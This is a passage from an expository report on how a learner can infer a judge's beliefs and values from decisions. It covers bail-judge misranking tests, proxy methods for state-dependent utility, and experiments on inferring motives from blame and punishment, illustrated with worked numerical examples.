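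Supplying accurate information also requires fair measurement. Bohren and colleagues cite research on baseball in which minority pitchers expect umpires to discriminate against them and pitch differently, which worsens their statistics. An employer who relied on such statistics would be using numbers already affected by other people's discrimination. Information can also backfire by drawing attention to a difference, so an employer who learns that a productivity gap is smaller than she thought may still give it more weight than before.

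A third method is to vary how much evidence the evaluator has about each person. Suppose the employer in the numerical example sees the average of two test results instead of one result. The group average then counts for half as much relative to the test evidence. If she believes that women are as productive as men but demands 6.4 from them, the score she requires falls from 6.75 to 6.575. If she has no taste for discrimination but believes that women's average is 3, it falls from 6.75 to 6.375. A learner who observes both required scores can calculate her standard by doubling the two-test score and subtracting the one-test score, which gives 6.4 in the first case and 6 in the second.

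The two results must come from the same kind of test. If the employer sees an exam score first and then a record of the worker's education, she may trust the score more for men and the record more for women, in which case the calculation fails. Even when the method works, it reveals her taste without showing which of her beliefs is wrong.

The same method might help with Alice's ratings of careers for Bea. As Alice sees more of Bea's own choices, her projection should fade, but her paternalism might not. If Alice's own values still influence her ratings after she has seen many of Bea's choices and learned from them, that influence is probably paternalism.

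### Decisions that no allowed preference could justify

In the model of Bohren and colleagues, a worker's group can affect both the employer's taste and the employer's beliefs. A learner could separate the two more easily with a feature that affects only beliefs, much as rainfall helped Koopmans's economist because it affected supply but not demand. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, uses such features to test whether bail judges make systematic mistakes. In his setting, the bail judge is also the judge in this report's sense, and the defendant is the target.

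New York City asks its judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. A judge can err by releasing someone who will not appear or by detaining someone who would have. Her values determine how bad she thinks each error is. If she thinks the first is three times as bad as the second, she should release a defendant whose risk p satisfies 3p < 1 − p, which means p is below 25%. A judge who worries more about unnecessary detention will have a higher threshold.

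The learner knows neither the judge's threshold nor everything she saw in the courtroom, but some patterns of decisions are still impossible to justify. Suppose a judge handled many young defendants charged with minor offences. She released some who had missed court before, and 40% of them failed to appear. She detained some who had clean records, and at most 25% of them would have failed to appear.

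If her predictions were accurate, every defendant she released had a risk no higher than her threshold, given what she knew. The average risk of the people she released therefore can't exceed the threshold, so the threshold must be at least 40%. By the same reasoning, every defendant she detained had a risk at or above the threshold, so the threshold can't be higher than 25%. No threshold satisfies both conditions. Private information can't resolve the contradiction, because however the judge selected defendants within each group, the averages must still fall on the correct sides of her threshold. Rambachan calls this a misranking, and proves that for a broad class of preferences, decisions could be optimal if and only if they contain no misrankings.

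The argument assumes that the judge applies one threshold to both groups. If a defendant's record could affect her values directly, she might have a threshold of 45% for people who had missed court before and 20% for people who had not. That preference would be strange, but it would justify every decision in the example. Rambachan shows that if every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's values, her decisions can always be consistent with accurate predictions, as long as the people she detained could have been at least as risky as similar people she released.

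The researcher must therefore specify which characteristics may affect the judge's preferences and which may affect only her predictions. For example, he might assume that a judge may be more lenient towards young people but considers past missed hearings only as evidence of risk. Rambachan suggests that researchers follow assumptions common in earlier work, rely on legal or social rules about what a judge ought to consider, or repeat the test under several assumptions.

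Choosing which values the test allows a judge to have requires a normative assumption. If the choice follows legal rules, a failed test shows that no lawful set of values could justify her decisions. Her predictions may still be perfectly accurate, because she may care about something the law tells her to ignore.

### Outcomes for released defendants only

When a judge detains a defendant, the court cannot observe whether he would have returned. Without further information, every detained defendant might have failed to appear, so the upper limit in the example would be 100% instead of 25%, and no judge would fail the test.

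Rambachan obtains a lower limit by using New York's practice of assigning cases to judges almost at random within a given courtroom and shift. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 100 defendants of the same kind. The lenient judge releases 95, and 10 of them fail to appear. The five she detained could add at most five more failures, so between 10 and 15 of her 100 defendants would have failed to appear if all had been released.

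Since the cases are assigned at random, the strict judge's 100 defendants should include about the same number of people who would fail to appear if released. She releases 60, of whom 5 fail to appear. So between 5 and 10 of the 40 people she detained, or 12.5% to 25%, would have failed to appear. The lenient judge's decisions make this estimate possible, even though the strict judge never released these people. The two judges don't need to share values or notice the same things in court.

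In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the same random assignment to estimate the average risk of white and Black defendants in New York. They attributed about two thirds of the gap in release rates to racial discrimination, and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025), which reuses their data, notes that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull considered an identification-at-infinity argument, which extrapolates from lenient judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. This can produce a single figure, but that figure may depend on the shape of the curve the researcher uses to extrapolate. Rambachan avoids the extrapolation and accepts a range instead.

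### What the New York decisions revealed

Rambachan tested the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, a total of 243,118 cases. The recorded characteristics produced 134,062 combinations, with about four cases each across his whole sample, which was too few to compare every type of defendant directly. He therefore trained a program on the records of defendants other judges had released, used it to predict risk, and sorted each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk.

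Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of these judges (five of the 25) made systematic prediction mistakes, assuming a judge's preferences could depend in any way on the defendant's race and age. The estimate rises to 24% if preferences may depend only on race, or on no characteristic at all, and to 32% if they may depend on race and on whether the charge was a felony. These estimates are cautious because he corrected for the chance of false alarms when testing many judges. Without the correction, between 48% and 56% of the judges failed the test.

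The figure probably rose to 32% because Rambachan sorted the defendants into different groups for that version of the test. Allowing the charge to affect preferences should by itself make decisions easier to justify.

The largest misrankings all involved defendants with very low or very high predicted risk, and most involved Black defendants. Where the data were informative, the judges who failed the test acted as if the difference between the safest and riskiest defendants was smaller than it was.

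Even this finding does not show what the judges believed. In an example of Rambachan's, two kinds of defendant have true risks of 80% and 20%. One judge estimates 67% and 33%, and another estimates 75% and 43%. Both underestimate the difference by the same amount, measured by the ratio of the odds. The second judge is more pessimistic about both kinds of defendant, but if she also tolerates more risk, she can make the same decisions as the first. The learner can therefore discover that a judge underestimates the difference in risk without discovering either her estimates or how much risk she tolerates.

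A failed test can have other explanations. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, acknowledge that a judge may learn about a defendant's family in court and care about it for its own sake. Suppose a mother has nobody to look after her small children. She may be more likely to miss a hearing, and detaining her would also do more harm. A judge could release her knowing the risk exactly, but if the data don't record her children, the researcher may think the judge made a mistake. This problem arises only when the unrecorded circumstance raises both the risk and the harm of detention, or lowers both.

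A judge might also be trying to prevent something other than missed hearings. Rambachan found similar results when also counting new arrests as failures. But *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists deterrence and retribution among the considerations that judges may weigh besides predicted risk. New York changed its bail laws substantially in 2019, so the estimates may not describe its judges today.

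### Finding a mistake without finding the values

If its assumptions hold, Rambachan's test can prove that a judge has made mistakes, without revealing what she values, by showing that no preference of the allowed kind fits her decisions. For a judge who passes, it leaves a range of possible values. If the riskiest group she released had a failure rate of 15%, and the lowest upper limit on any detained group's failure rate is 25%, her threshold could be anywhere between the two. Passing doesn't show that her predictions are good, because she may have made mistakes that are consistent with some allowed preference.

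The same reasoning could apply to Alice. Suppose she has two friends who are alike in every respect that could affect what she thinks is good for them, and she recommends music more strongly to the one who wants it less. Her love of the law can't explain this, because it should affect both recommendations equally. Leaving aside reporting error, she must have misread at least one of them. A learner could reach this conclusion without knowing how much weight she gives her own values, but would need the friends' own answers to know which one wanted music less.

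Knowing where a judge makes mistakes may also be enough to correct some of them. Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who failed the test with a statistical rule. When the rule decided only the cases with very high or very low predicted risk, the results were at least as good as the judges' own decisions, however he weighed missed hearings against unnecessary detention. They were up to 20% better on his worst-case measure of social welfare. When the rule decided every case, the results were up to 25% worse under some weightings. The judges may have had useful information about the medium-risk cases that the rule lacked.

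### Judges who follow a formula

More recent work shows that a learner can conclude little from being able to predict a judge's decisions. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In each case, the magistrate decided whether to recommend a personal bond, which releases a defendant without paying money first. For each of 21 magistrates, the researchers looked for short sets of yes-or-no questions, about things like age and previous warrants, that would reproduce that magistrate's decisions.

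For 17 of the 21 magistrates, such a formula reproduced at least 85% of their decisions. High accuracy was easier to reach because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, and the researchers first set aside the cases that none of their good formulas could predict. The formulas also differed from one magistrate to another. Similar cases had the same result about 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, but only about 55% when different magistrates did.

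The researchers set aside between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions. They read the hearing records for a sample of these and found an explanation for every one. Either someone had entered the data wrongly, or the magistrate knew about charges in another county or some detail of the case that was not in the database. A learner that treated these decisions as evidence of unusual values or careless prediction would have been wrong.

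The predictable decisions could mislead a learner too. Some magistrates tended to grant personal bonds to people whom the immigration authorities had asked the county to hold. The case forms suggested that these magistrates expected the immigration authorities to deal with the defendant, but a learner that saw only the decisions could infer sympathy for immigrants.

Two other magistrates appeared to disagree in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or under. One may have thought young people were more likely to miss court, or the two may have agreed about the risk and differed over how much harm detention does to someone that age. The researchers modelled only the magistrates' decisions and had no data on what defendants did after release, so they could not use Rambachan's test to choose between these explanations.

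## Judges with a stake in what they report

Bohren and colleagues offered some employers a reward for estimating workers' scores accurately. Such a reward encourages honesty if the judge values it equally whatever the truth turns out to be. That is plausible for employers judging strangers, but less so for people judging relatives or friends.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, describes a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome. His wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers to pay her $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she would pay at most $10,000 for the policy. A learner who assumed she valued money equally whether or not he recovered would conclude she thought he had a 90% chance of recovering. In fact, an extra dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together.

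Economists say the wife has state-dependent utility, because how much an outcome matters to her depends on which state of the world is true. At the highest price she will pay, her expected loss if he recovers must equal her expected gain if he doesn't. We calculate each by multiplying its probability, how much it matters to her, and the amount in thousands of dollars. Her real beliefs and values make the two equal, because 0.1 × 81 × 10 = 0.9 × 1 × 90. So do the learner's mistaken ones, because 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 0.1 × 1 × 90.

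### Savage's assumption

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a person's probabilities from her choices between acts, where an act specifies what she will get in each possible state. The theory yields a single set of probabilities only by assuming that a given outcome has the same utility in every state.

A person can satisfy Savage's axioms without meeting this assumption, even though some of the axioms require her to rank outcomes the same way in every state. The wife meets that requirement, since she prefers more money to less whether or not her husband recovers. Tsakas (2025) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that this shows only that some model with constant utilities fits her choices, and that models with other utilities fit them equally well. *Local Expected Utility in Infinite Dimensions* (2026) credits the economist Edi Karni with a similar argument, that Savage's axioms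 also support state-dependent utilities. Savage admitted in a letter to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

The assumption is harmless if the learner only wants to predict which insurance the wife will buy, because all the models make the same prediction. It matters when someone uses her inferred belief for another purpose. Suppose her husband's employer relies on her opinion and will extend his contract only if he has more than an 80% chance of recovering. An employer who inferred her belief from her choice of insurance would extend the contract, even though she thinks her husband will probably stay paralysed.

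Caring which answer is true causes this problem only when the truth changes the value of what the judge stands to win or lose. If her husband's recovery would make the wife happier, but an extra dollar would be worth the same to her either way, her bets would reveal her belief.

### Two accounts of Alice's advice

The same ambiguity arises when a judge is unsure what the target wants. Suppose Alice does not know whether Bea wants quiet or a career. Her verdict on each suggestion she could make is the average of how good she thinks it would be in each case, weighted by how likely she thinks that case is. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, and values suggesting a country cottage at 4 if Bea wants quiet and −2 if Bea wants a career, her verdict is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1. She would reach the same verdict with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 2.5 and −5.

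This works for every suggestion. Let b(s) be the probability that Alice gives to state s, and v(a, s) the value she gives to action a in that state. Her verdict on the action is the sum of b(s) · v(a, s) over all the states. Now choose any other probabilities b′(s), none of them zero, and rescale the values:

v′(a, s) = v(a, s) · b(s) / b′(s)

Then b′(s) · v′(a, s) equals b(s) · v(a, s) in every state, so every verdict stays the same. In Alice's case, the rescaling multiplies all the values for "Bea wants quiet" by 0.625 and all the values for "Bea wants a career" by 2.5.

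| What Alice could do | Values (quiet, career) at odds of 0.5 and 0.5 | Values (quiet, career) at odds of 0.8 and 0.2 | Verdict on either account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest a cottage | 4, −2 | 2.5, −5 | 1 |
| Suggest a job at a law firm | −2, 6 | −1.25, 15 | 2 |
| Suggest the cottage if Bea wants quiet, otherwise do nothing | 4, 0 | 2.5, 0 | 2 |

Alice may be undecided about what Bea wants, or she may be fairly sure that Bea wants quiet but care much more about what happens if Bea wants a career. No set of verdicts can distinguish these two cases, even if it includes conditional plans like the one in the last row. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in a model where the value of a decision can depend on what would have happened under the alternatives. Choices in that model determine only the product of probability and utility.

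Asking Alice for a probability and paying her for accuracy would not solve the problem either. Researchers often use a quadratic scoring rule, which deducts a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Someone who cares only about her average earnings does best to report her true belief, provided that money is worth the same to her in both states. Otherwise, her best report satisfies

reported odds = believed odds × (value of a dollar in one state / value of a dollar in the other)

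The wife believes the odds of recovery are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 81 gives 9 to 1, so she does best to report 90%.

### Asking about something the judge has no stake in

Tsakas's solution is to ask the wife about something else, which he calls a proxy. Suppose her husband can take part in a trial of a new drug without knowing it. The proxy is whether he receives the drug or a placebo, and it must meet four conditions:

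- The wife knows how likely each outcome of the proxy is. Here the researchers tell her that he has a 50% chance of receiving the placebo.
- Some outcome of the proxy leaves her belief as it was. If he receives the placebo, she thinks his chance of recovering is the same as it would have been without the trial.
- She thinks the proxy is related to his recovery, because she expects the drug to help.
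- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which treatment he received.

The researcher asks her how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. She is paid only for her answer to the question that matches what happens. If he recovers, money is worth a lot to her, but it is worth the same whether he had the drug or the placebo. Her stake therefore multiplies the value of every possible payment for that question by the same number, which doesn't change her best answer.

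In Tsakas's example, she answers 12.5% if he recovers and 75% if he stays paralysed. Let x be her probability that he will recover, given that he is in the trial. Her answers must average out to the 50% chance of a placebo that the researchers announced:

0.125x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.5

So x is 0.4, which is enough to fill in the rest of her beliefs.

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
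| He has the drug | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| He has the placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

She thinks he recovers in 0.05/0.5, or 10%, of the cases in which he has the placebo. This is the belief she held before the trial. The learner can now also work out from the insurance that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

Tsakas proves that this method can recover a belief about any finite number of states. The proxy needs at least as many outcomes as states, and the judge's answers for one state must not be a weighted combination of her answers for the others. Tsakas describes two earlier methods that need more money or data. Karni's approaches the true belief only as the rewards grow without limit, and Jay Lu's needs many choices made after independent signals. Lu's method could suit loan officers, who make many similar decisions, but not a wife whose only case is her sick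 husband.

### A proxy question about Bea

When no suitable trial is under way, Tsakas suggests using other people's predictions as a proxy. For Bea, the learner could ask several of her friends to write "quiet" or "career" on a card, whichever they think she wants. The learner mixes these cards in a box with filler cards that reflect nobody's opinion, half marked "quiet" and half marked "career". The learner then draws a card marked "quiet", shows it to Alice, and tells her that half of the "quiet" cards in the box came from friends.

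The proxy is whether this card came from a friend. The learner asks Alice how likely that is if Bea wants quiet, and how likely it is if Bea wants a career. Suppose she answers 60% and one third. Half of the "quiet" cards are fillers, so these answers, weighted by how likely Alice now thinks each of Bea's wants is, must average 50%. That means she now thinks it 62.5% likely that Bea wants quiet. The chance that Bea wants quiet and the card is a filler is therefore 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25. Dividing by the 0.5 chance that the card is a filler gives 50%, which is how likely Alice would have thought it that Bea wants quiet without the card.

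Alice is therefore undecided about whether Bea wants quiet. Her verdict of 2 on the conditional plan now shows that she values suggesting the cottage at 4 if Bea does want quiet, with doing nothing counted as 0. If Alice had been 80% sure that Bea wants quiet and had trusted the friends equally, she would have answered about 54% and 28%.

The learner's announcement must be about the "quiet" cards alone. If Alice heard that half of all the cards came from friends, the chance she gave to a "quiet" card coming from a friend would depend on how likely she thought friends were to write "quiet". That depends on her belief about Bea, which the learner does not know. Alice also should not know how many cards of each kind are in the box, or she could work out how many friends had written "quiet".

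Even a good proxy recovers only what Alice believes. If Alice thinks Bea wants a career because Alice would want one herself, the learner will recover that projected belief from the cards. This would still help the learner tell projection from paternalism, which was not possible with the Wisconsin data.

Paying Alice for her answers also requires someone to find out what Bea wants. A learner who can ask Bea later can use this method to study Alice as a judge. When the target is a patient who will never be able to answer, the learner can only question Alice without a reward and hope she answers honestly.

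### How a proxy can fail

The condition most likely to fail is that the judge doesn't care about the proxy once she knows the state. Tsakas gives the example of a student who predicts whether she will win a maths contest. The proxy might be whether her opponents received extra training. But if she wins, she would rather have beaten trained opponents, so how much she values a reward could depend on the proxy. Tsakas suggests instead telling her that a small sample of her opponents did worse than she did, and that there is a 50% chance that this is true.

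Alice might similarly care whether the card came from a friend, perhaps because she resents people who claim to know Bea better than she does. Suppose she believes that the answers are 60% and one third, but the reward is worth twice as much to her if the card came from a friend. Under the quadratic rule, she would double the odds and report 75% and 50%. These average to 50% only if the first gets no weight, so the learner would conclude that Alice was certain Bea wanted a career. If the reward was worth three times as much, both answers would be above 50%, so no weighting could average them to 50% and the learner would at least know that something was wrong. In general, according to Tsakas, a learner can tell from a judge's choices that she cares about the proxy, but can never confirm that she doesn't.

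Small errors in Alice's reports can also distort the estimate. If she reported 55% and 35% instead of 60% and one third, the learner would estimate her belief at 67.5% instead of 50%. People also tend to give new evidence too much or too little weight, whereas the calculation assumes they follow the rules of probability. Tsakas suggests measuring this tendency with separate tasks in which the researcher knows the right answer, and then correcting for it.

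Asking many judges would average out some of the noise, but if their answers are anonymous, a learner may not be able to work out what the individual judges believe. *Belief Identification in Populations* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Muniz-Langle, 2026) shows that a method that recovers one person's full belief from her beliefs about separate events need not work for a population. Suppose three friends estimate the probabilities that Bea wants quiet, a career or travel, in that order, as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3). A learner who sees only the anonymous answers about each possibility finds 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for all three. Friends who believed (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) would produce the same answers.

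### Detecting a distorted report

Sometimes a learner only needs to know whether a judge is exaggerating. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows how to find out with one extra choice. Suppose a Democrat reports how likely her candidate is to win an election, under a scoring rule that pays in chances of winning a $10,000 prize. She then chooses between two coin tosses. In the risky toss, heads gives her the prize and sends $10,000 to the candidate's campaign, while tails pays nothing. In the hedging toss, heads gives her the prize and tails sends $10,000 to the campaign.

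The campaign has a 50% chance of receiving the donation whichever toss she chooses, so her choice can't help her candidate. It only determines whether she wins the prize when the campaign gets the donation, which improves the candidate's chances, or when it doesn't. If money is worth more to her after a victory, she will choose the risky toss. The same preference would have led her to report too high a probability of victory. So choosing the risky toss means her report was too high, and choosing the hedging toss means it was too low. If she is indifferent, her report was accurate and the learner has her true belief.

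The learner doesn't need to know how much the donation helps, but the judge must care about the donation only because of its effect on the result. The method also doesn't measure how much the judge exaggerates, since a Democrat who believes 50% makes the same choice whether they report 55% or 90%.

Using this method with Alice would be awkward. The learner would need to make Bea more likely to want a career, perhaps by arranging for her to spend a week with an orchestra, and this would change the preference it was trying to discover. If Bea had already made up her mind, there might be no such action. Tsakas considers replacing the action with evidence that could point either way, but the judge would have to think both results equally likely, and the learner could not arrange that without already knowing the judge's belief. The cards avoid this difficulty because the proxy method also works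 for facts that are already settled.

### When someone will act on the report

Alice may also misreport because she wants to influence what happens to Bea. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, studies contracts with an expert who cares about a decision that depends on her forecast. Cowgill proves that if experts with any given belief may differ in how much they care about the decision, a contract in which the expert reports only her belief cannot both make honesty her best choice and let the decision depend on her report. A contract in which she also reports how much she cares can do both, though it may require paying her extra for telling the truth.

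A daughter who predicts her unconscious father's wishes is in a similar position, because doctors may act on what she says. It therefore makes sense to ask her both what she wants for him and what she thinks he would choose. But Cowgill's contracts also require that someone can later check the forecast against the facts, which may never be possible in her father's case.

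## Authorities who punish and colleagues who praise

Tsakas and Cowgill design questions or contracts that get a judge to reveal what she believes. People can rarely use such methods in ordinary life. They hear that a teacher punished one pupil, or that a manager praised one colleague, and work out the rest for themselves. Two groups of psychologists have studied how people do this, but they assume the listener knows different things about the judge.

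Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference from social evaluation*, asked participants to infer what someone had done from the praise or blame he received. The researchers assumed that listeners share the judge's standards, much as Armstrong assumes that people share a way of reading one another. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, left the judge's motives unknown, so participants had to infer them together with how wrong the punished act was. Neither wrongness nor effort, which Davis and colleagues studied most closely, is a preference. But effort is evidence of one, because people usually go to more trouble for things they want more.

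### Working backwards from blame

In one of the stories used by Davis and colleagues, Andrew gets a failing grade for a group project with Amanda and George, and blames George more than Amanda. Participants had to say which of the two hadn't tried very hard. The researchers propose that people answer such questions with Bayes' rule:

P(cause | verdict) = P(verdict | cause) · P(cause) / P(verdict)

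P(verdict | cause) is the probability that the judge would give this verdict if that cause were the true one. A listener who shares the judge's standards can estimate it by asking whom she herself would blame. Suppose George and Amanda are equally likely to have been the lazy one, and Andrew would blame George with probability 0.8 if George was lazy and 0.3 if Amanda was. After hearing Andrew blame George, the listener should be about 73% sure that George was lazy.

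In the first experiment, 50 participants read 15 stories of this kind, which covered ability, effort, knowledge, intention and closeness. For example, if someone with a flat tyre blames one friend more than another for not helping, the first friend is probably better at fixing tyres. On average, participants chose the person the researchers had predicted in 13.2 of the 15 stories.

The inference works only if Andrew's blame depends on who was lazy. If he dislikes George and would blame him with probability 0.8 either way, the listener learns nothing and should stay at 50%. A listener who thinks there is an even chance that Andrew dislikes George should end up at 59%. Davis and colleagues gave participants little information about the judges, which they acknowledge is a limitation. They point out that parents tend to overpraise their children, so a rave review from a performer's mother leaves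 some doubt about the performance.

### The colleague's route to the office

The second experiment connects praise to a preference. Fifty participants saw 48 maps. Each showed a man's route from home to the office by way of a coffee shop, where he picked up a coffee for a colleague. Crossing an ordinary square took 1 unit of effort and crossing a busy one took 3. Participants rated how much praise he deserved, from 0 to 100.

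Davis and colleagues assume that he would do the favour only if it was worth more to him than the extra effort:

value of the favour > cost of his route − cost of going straight to work

On one map, his route cost 23 and the direct route would have cost 13, so he must have valued the favour at more than 10. This is only a lower bound. If the coffee shop is on his way to work, the extra cost is zero, and he could be barely willing to help or willing to cross the whole town. He will get little praise in either case, so a listener shouldn't take weak praise as a sign that he doesn't care about his colleague.

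Participants mostly praised the man for the extra effort. The extra effort correlated with their average ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the total effort the route required. Using both measures raised the correlation only to 0.93, and the extra effort alone best described the ratings of 31 of the 50 participants.

Another 50 people were then told, for example, that Lisa had given David low praise, and judged which of two routes he had taken. Their answers to 36 such questions broadly followed the first group's ratings, but depended more on the total length of the route. On one pair of maps, David's first route had a length of 15 and passed the coffee shop without a detour, while the second had a length of only 6 but included a detour of 4. Low praise points to the first route by the standard most people used when they gave praise, but a listener who compares total lengths will choose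 the second.

The same shortcut can lead a listener to the wrong conclusion about a preference. On another pair of maps, participants tended to think that the man who received high praise had taken the longer route, although the coffee shop was on his way. They credited him with a strong wish to help when the favour took no extra effort. Davis and colleagues suggest that participants may have simplified the task because they had to work out the detour on two maps at once. The differences in fit were small, but they suggest that a listener can share a judge's standards and still reason poorly from a judgment back to the person judged.

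### Blame in a group

The third experiment tested whether people can still work backwards when several people contribute to a failure. Three fishermen split their earnings equally, but can sell their catch only if they clear the fallen trees from the road. A fisherman's strength, from 1 to 3, is the number of sacks of fish he can catch or trees he can clear in a day. The men know one another's strengths but can't discuss who should do what.

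Fifty participants first judged what one of the fishermen should do. Another 59 rated how much each man was to blame when the group earned less than it could have. Their ratings depended on whether the man had made a sensible choice and how close he came to being able to change the result by himself. A model that combined both factors correlated with the ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.77 using only whether the choice was sensible and 0.73 using only the man's influence on the result.

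A final group of 50 participants, after the researchers excluded another 40 who failed attention checks, saw how the blame was divided and inferred missing facts. In one scenario, two men of strength 1 and one of strength 3 all went fishing. If the two weak men received most of the blame, participants inferred that one tree had blocked the road, since either of them could have cleared it. If the strong man received most of the blame, they inferred three trees. The combined model again predicted the answers best.

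The instructions were deliberately vague about who was blaming the fishermen, but made clear that the men weren't blaming one another. So participants had no reason to suspect that the judge was, say, the strong man's brother.

### When the judge's motives are unknown

Radkani and colleagues gave participants reasons for such suspicions. The six scenarios took place in invented societies with unfamiliar acts and punishments. In one, an authority called Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Because participants had no opinions about daxing, the researchers could control what participants believed beforehand. Before and after learning each possible response, participants rated how wrong daxing was, how much Paji cared about justice, whether Paji was biased for or against Tudo, and how selfish Paji was.

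The researchers' model assumes that observers expect an authority to weigh three consequences of each possible punishment. Leaving out constants that scale the terms, the authority's score for a punishment p is

U(p) = b · T(p) + j · J(p) + s · S(p)

Here T(p) is the effect on the person punished, which is zero if the authority does nothing and negative otherwise. J(p) is highest when the punishment is proportionate to the wrongness of the act, and S(p) is the authority's own gain or loss. The weights b, j and s represent the authority's motives: b is negative if the authority wants to hurt the person and positive if the authority wants to protect him, while j and s measure concern for justice and for personal gain. The authority usually chooses the response with the highest score, and the observer uses Bayes' rule to infer the three weights and the wrongness of the act together.

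This gives the observer four unknowns and one observed choice. A harsh punishment could mean that the act was serious or that the authority was hostile, just as a low wage offer could reflect an employer's beliefs or her tastes. Observers have to rely on what they already believe.

The first of three preregistered studies, with 358 participants, varied those beliefs. When participants knew nothing about the act but had read that the authority cared about justice, they rated the act 1.28 points more wrong on a seven-point scale if she punished it than if she did nothing. When they had read that she did not particularly care about justice, this difference was 0.59 points smaller. Radkani and colleagues call this a failure to communicate wrongness, but their figures imply that about half the effect remained.

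When participants already had information about the act, they learned about the authority instead. Punishing a harmful act made her seem more just, while punishing a harmless one made her seem unjust and hostile. If she ignored a harmful act, participants suspected her of favouring the offender. In an earlier paper with the same title, Radkani and Saxe (2023) reported a similar experiment with 100 people. Those participants were more likely to answer "I don't know" about the wrongness of an act when the authority had little interest in justice.

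The second study, with 535 participants, varied whether the authority was the offender's ally or competitor. The third, with 361, varied whether punishing left the authority worse or better off, and brought the total to 1,254 participants. The researchers fitted their model to the first study only and used it to predict how beliefs would change in the other two. The correlations were 0.87 for wrongness, 0.77 for justice, 0.90 for bias and 0.65 for selfishness. Simpler models that predicted each belief directly from the punishment's consequences reached at most 0.70, 0.45, 0.81 and 0.49.

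These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's conclusions, not whether those conclusions are correct, because there is no fact about whether daxing is wrong. Davis and colleagues similarly say they had no clear standard of accuracy for rewarding participants.

### An answer that comes from the prior

A simpler example shows how much the answer can depend on the observer. Suppose a just authority punishes wrong acts with probability 0.9 and innocent ones with probability 0.1, while a biased authority punishes either with probability 0.8. Two observers see an authority punish an act. Beforehand, both thought the act equally likely to be wrong or innocent, but the trusting observer put the probability that the authority was just at 0.9, and the suspicious one put it at 0.1.

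For the trusting observer, the probability of seeing a punishment was 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89 if the act was wrong, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 if it was innocent. She should therefore think the act wrong with probability 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.17) = 0.84. The suspicious observer reasons equally correctly from the same evidence, but his two probabilities are 0.81 and 0.73, so he should think the act wrong with probability 0.53.

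The same calculation applies to Alice's advice. Suppose a faithful adviser recommends law with probability 0.9 if Bea wants it and 0.1 if she doesn't, while an adviser who loves law recommends it with probability 0.8 either way. After Alice recommends law, a listener could be 84% or 53% sure that Bea wants it, depending on how much he already trusted Alice.

The prior lets each observer reach an answer, but it doesn't make the wrongness of the act identifiable. Suppose they see the authority punish the same kind of act in 80% of thousands of cases. Both will conclude that she is biased. Since a biased authority treats wrong and innocent acts alike, both will return to their initial 50% belief that the act is wrong, and further verdicts on that act won't help.

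If she punishes it in 90% of cases instead, both observers will conclude that she is just and the act is wrong, but only because they know that a biased authority would have punished slightly less often. If a biased authority also punished everything with probability 0.9, the observers could not distinguish her from a just authority responding to a wrong act. The trusting observer would eventually settle at 0.91 and the suspicious one at 0.53.

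### How shared evidence can divide people

Radkani and colleagues tested how repeated punishments affect a divided society. In a fourth study, 57 people read that daxing was harmful, and 52 read nothing about daxing but learned that the authority cared about justice. Everyone then watched the authority harshly punish four people for daxing on four consecutive days. The two groups ended up agreeing that daxing was wrong and the authority was just.

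The result was different when the researchers compared the first group with 56 people who had read that daxing was harmless. After the four punishments, the two groups' ratings were still 2 points apart on the seven-point scale about daxing, and about 1.7 points apart on how much the authority cared about justice, although both groups had started out uncertain about her. The model had predicted that the disagreement would spread to their views of the authority. In MIT's article about the research, *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe says that people tend to assume that anyone who disagrees with them must have different evidence or be crazy. In this experiment, people who saw the same punishments could disagree without being crazy.

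In the first study, participants who scored higher on a measure of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers deference to authority and a desire for conformity, tended to think, even before they saw any punishment, that the invented authorities were more just and the acts more wrong. When the researchers simulated how participants would respond to four more punishments of a somewhat wrong act, the gap between people with high and low scores either persisted or grew.

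### Verdicts that would separate the motives

More verdicts help if they come from cases in which a just authority and a biased one would behave differently. In the worked example, both are likely to punish an act that everyone knows is wrong, so another such punishment adds little. An act that everyone knows is harmless is more useful, because a just authority would ignore it with probability 0.9 and a biased one with probability 0.2. Each time the authority ignores such an act, the odds that she is just increase by a factor of 4.5. After three such cases, the suspicious observer would assign a probability of 0.91 to her being just.

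The authority's treatment of her friends can also help. Suppose a biased authority punishes friends with probability 0.2, whatever they do. The table shows how sure each observer would be that the disputed act was wrong, given different evidence.

| What the observers see | Trusting observer | Suspicious observer |
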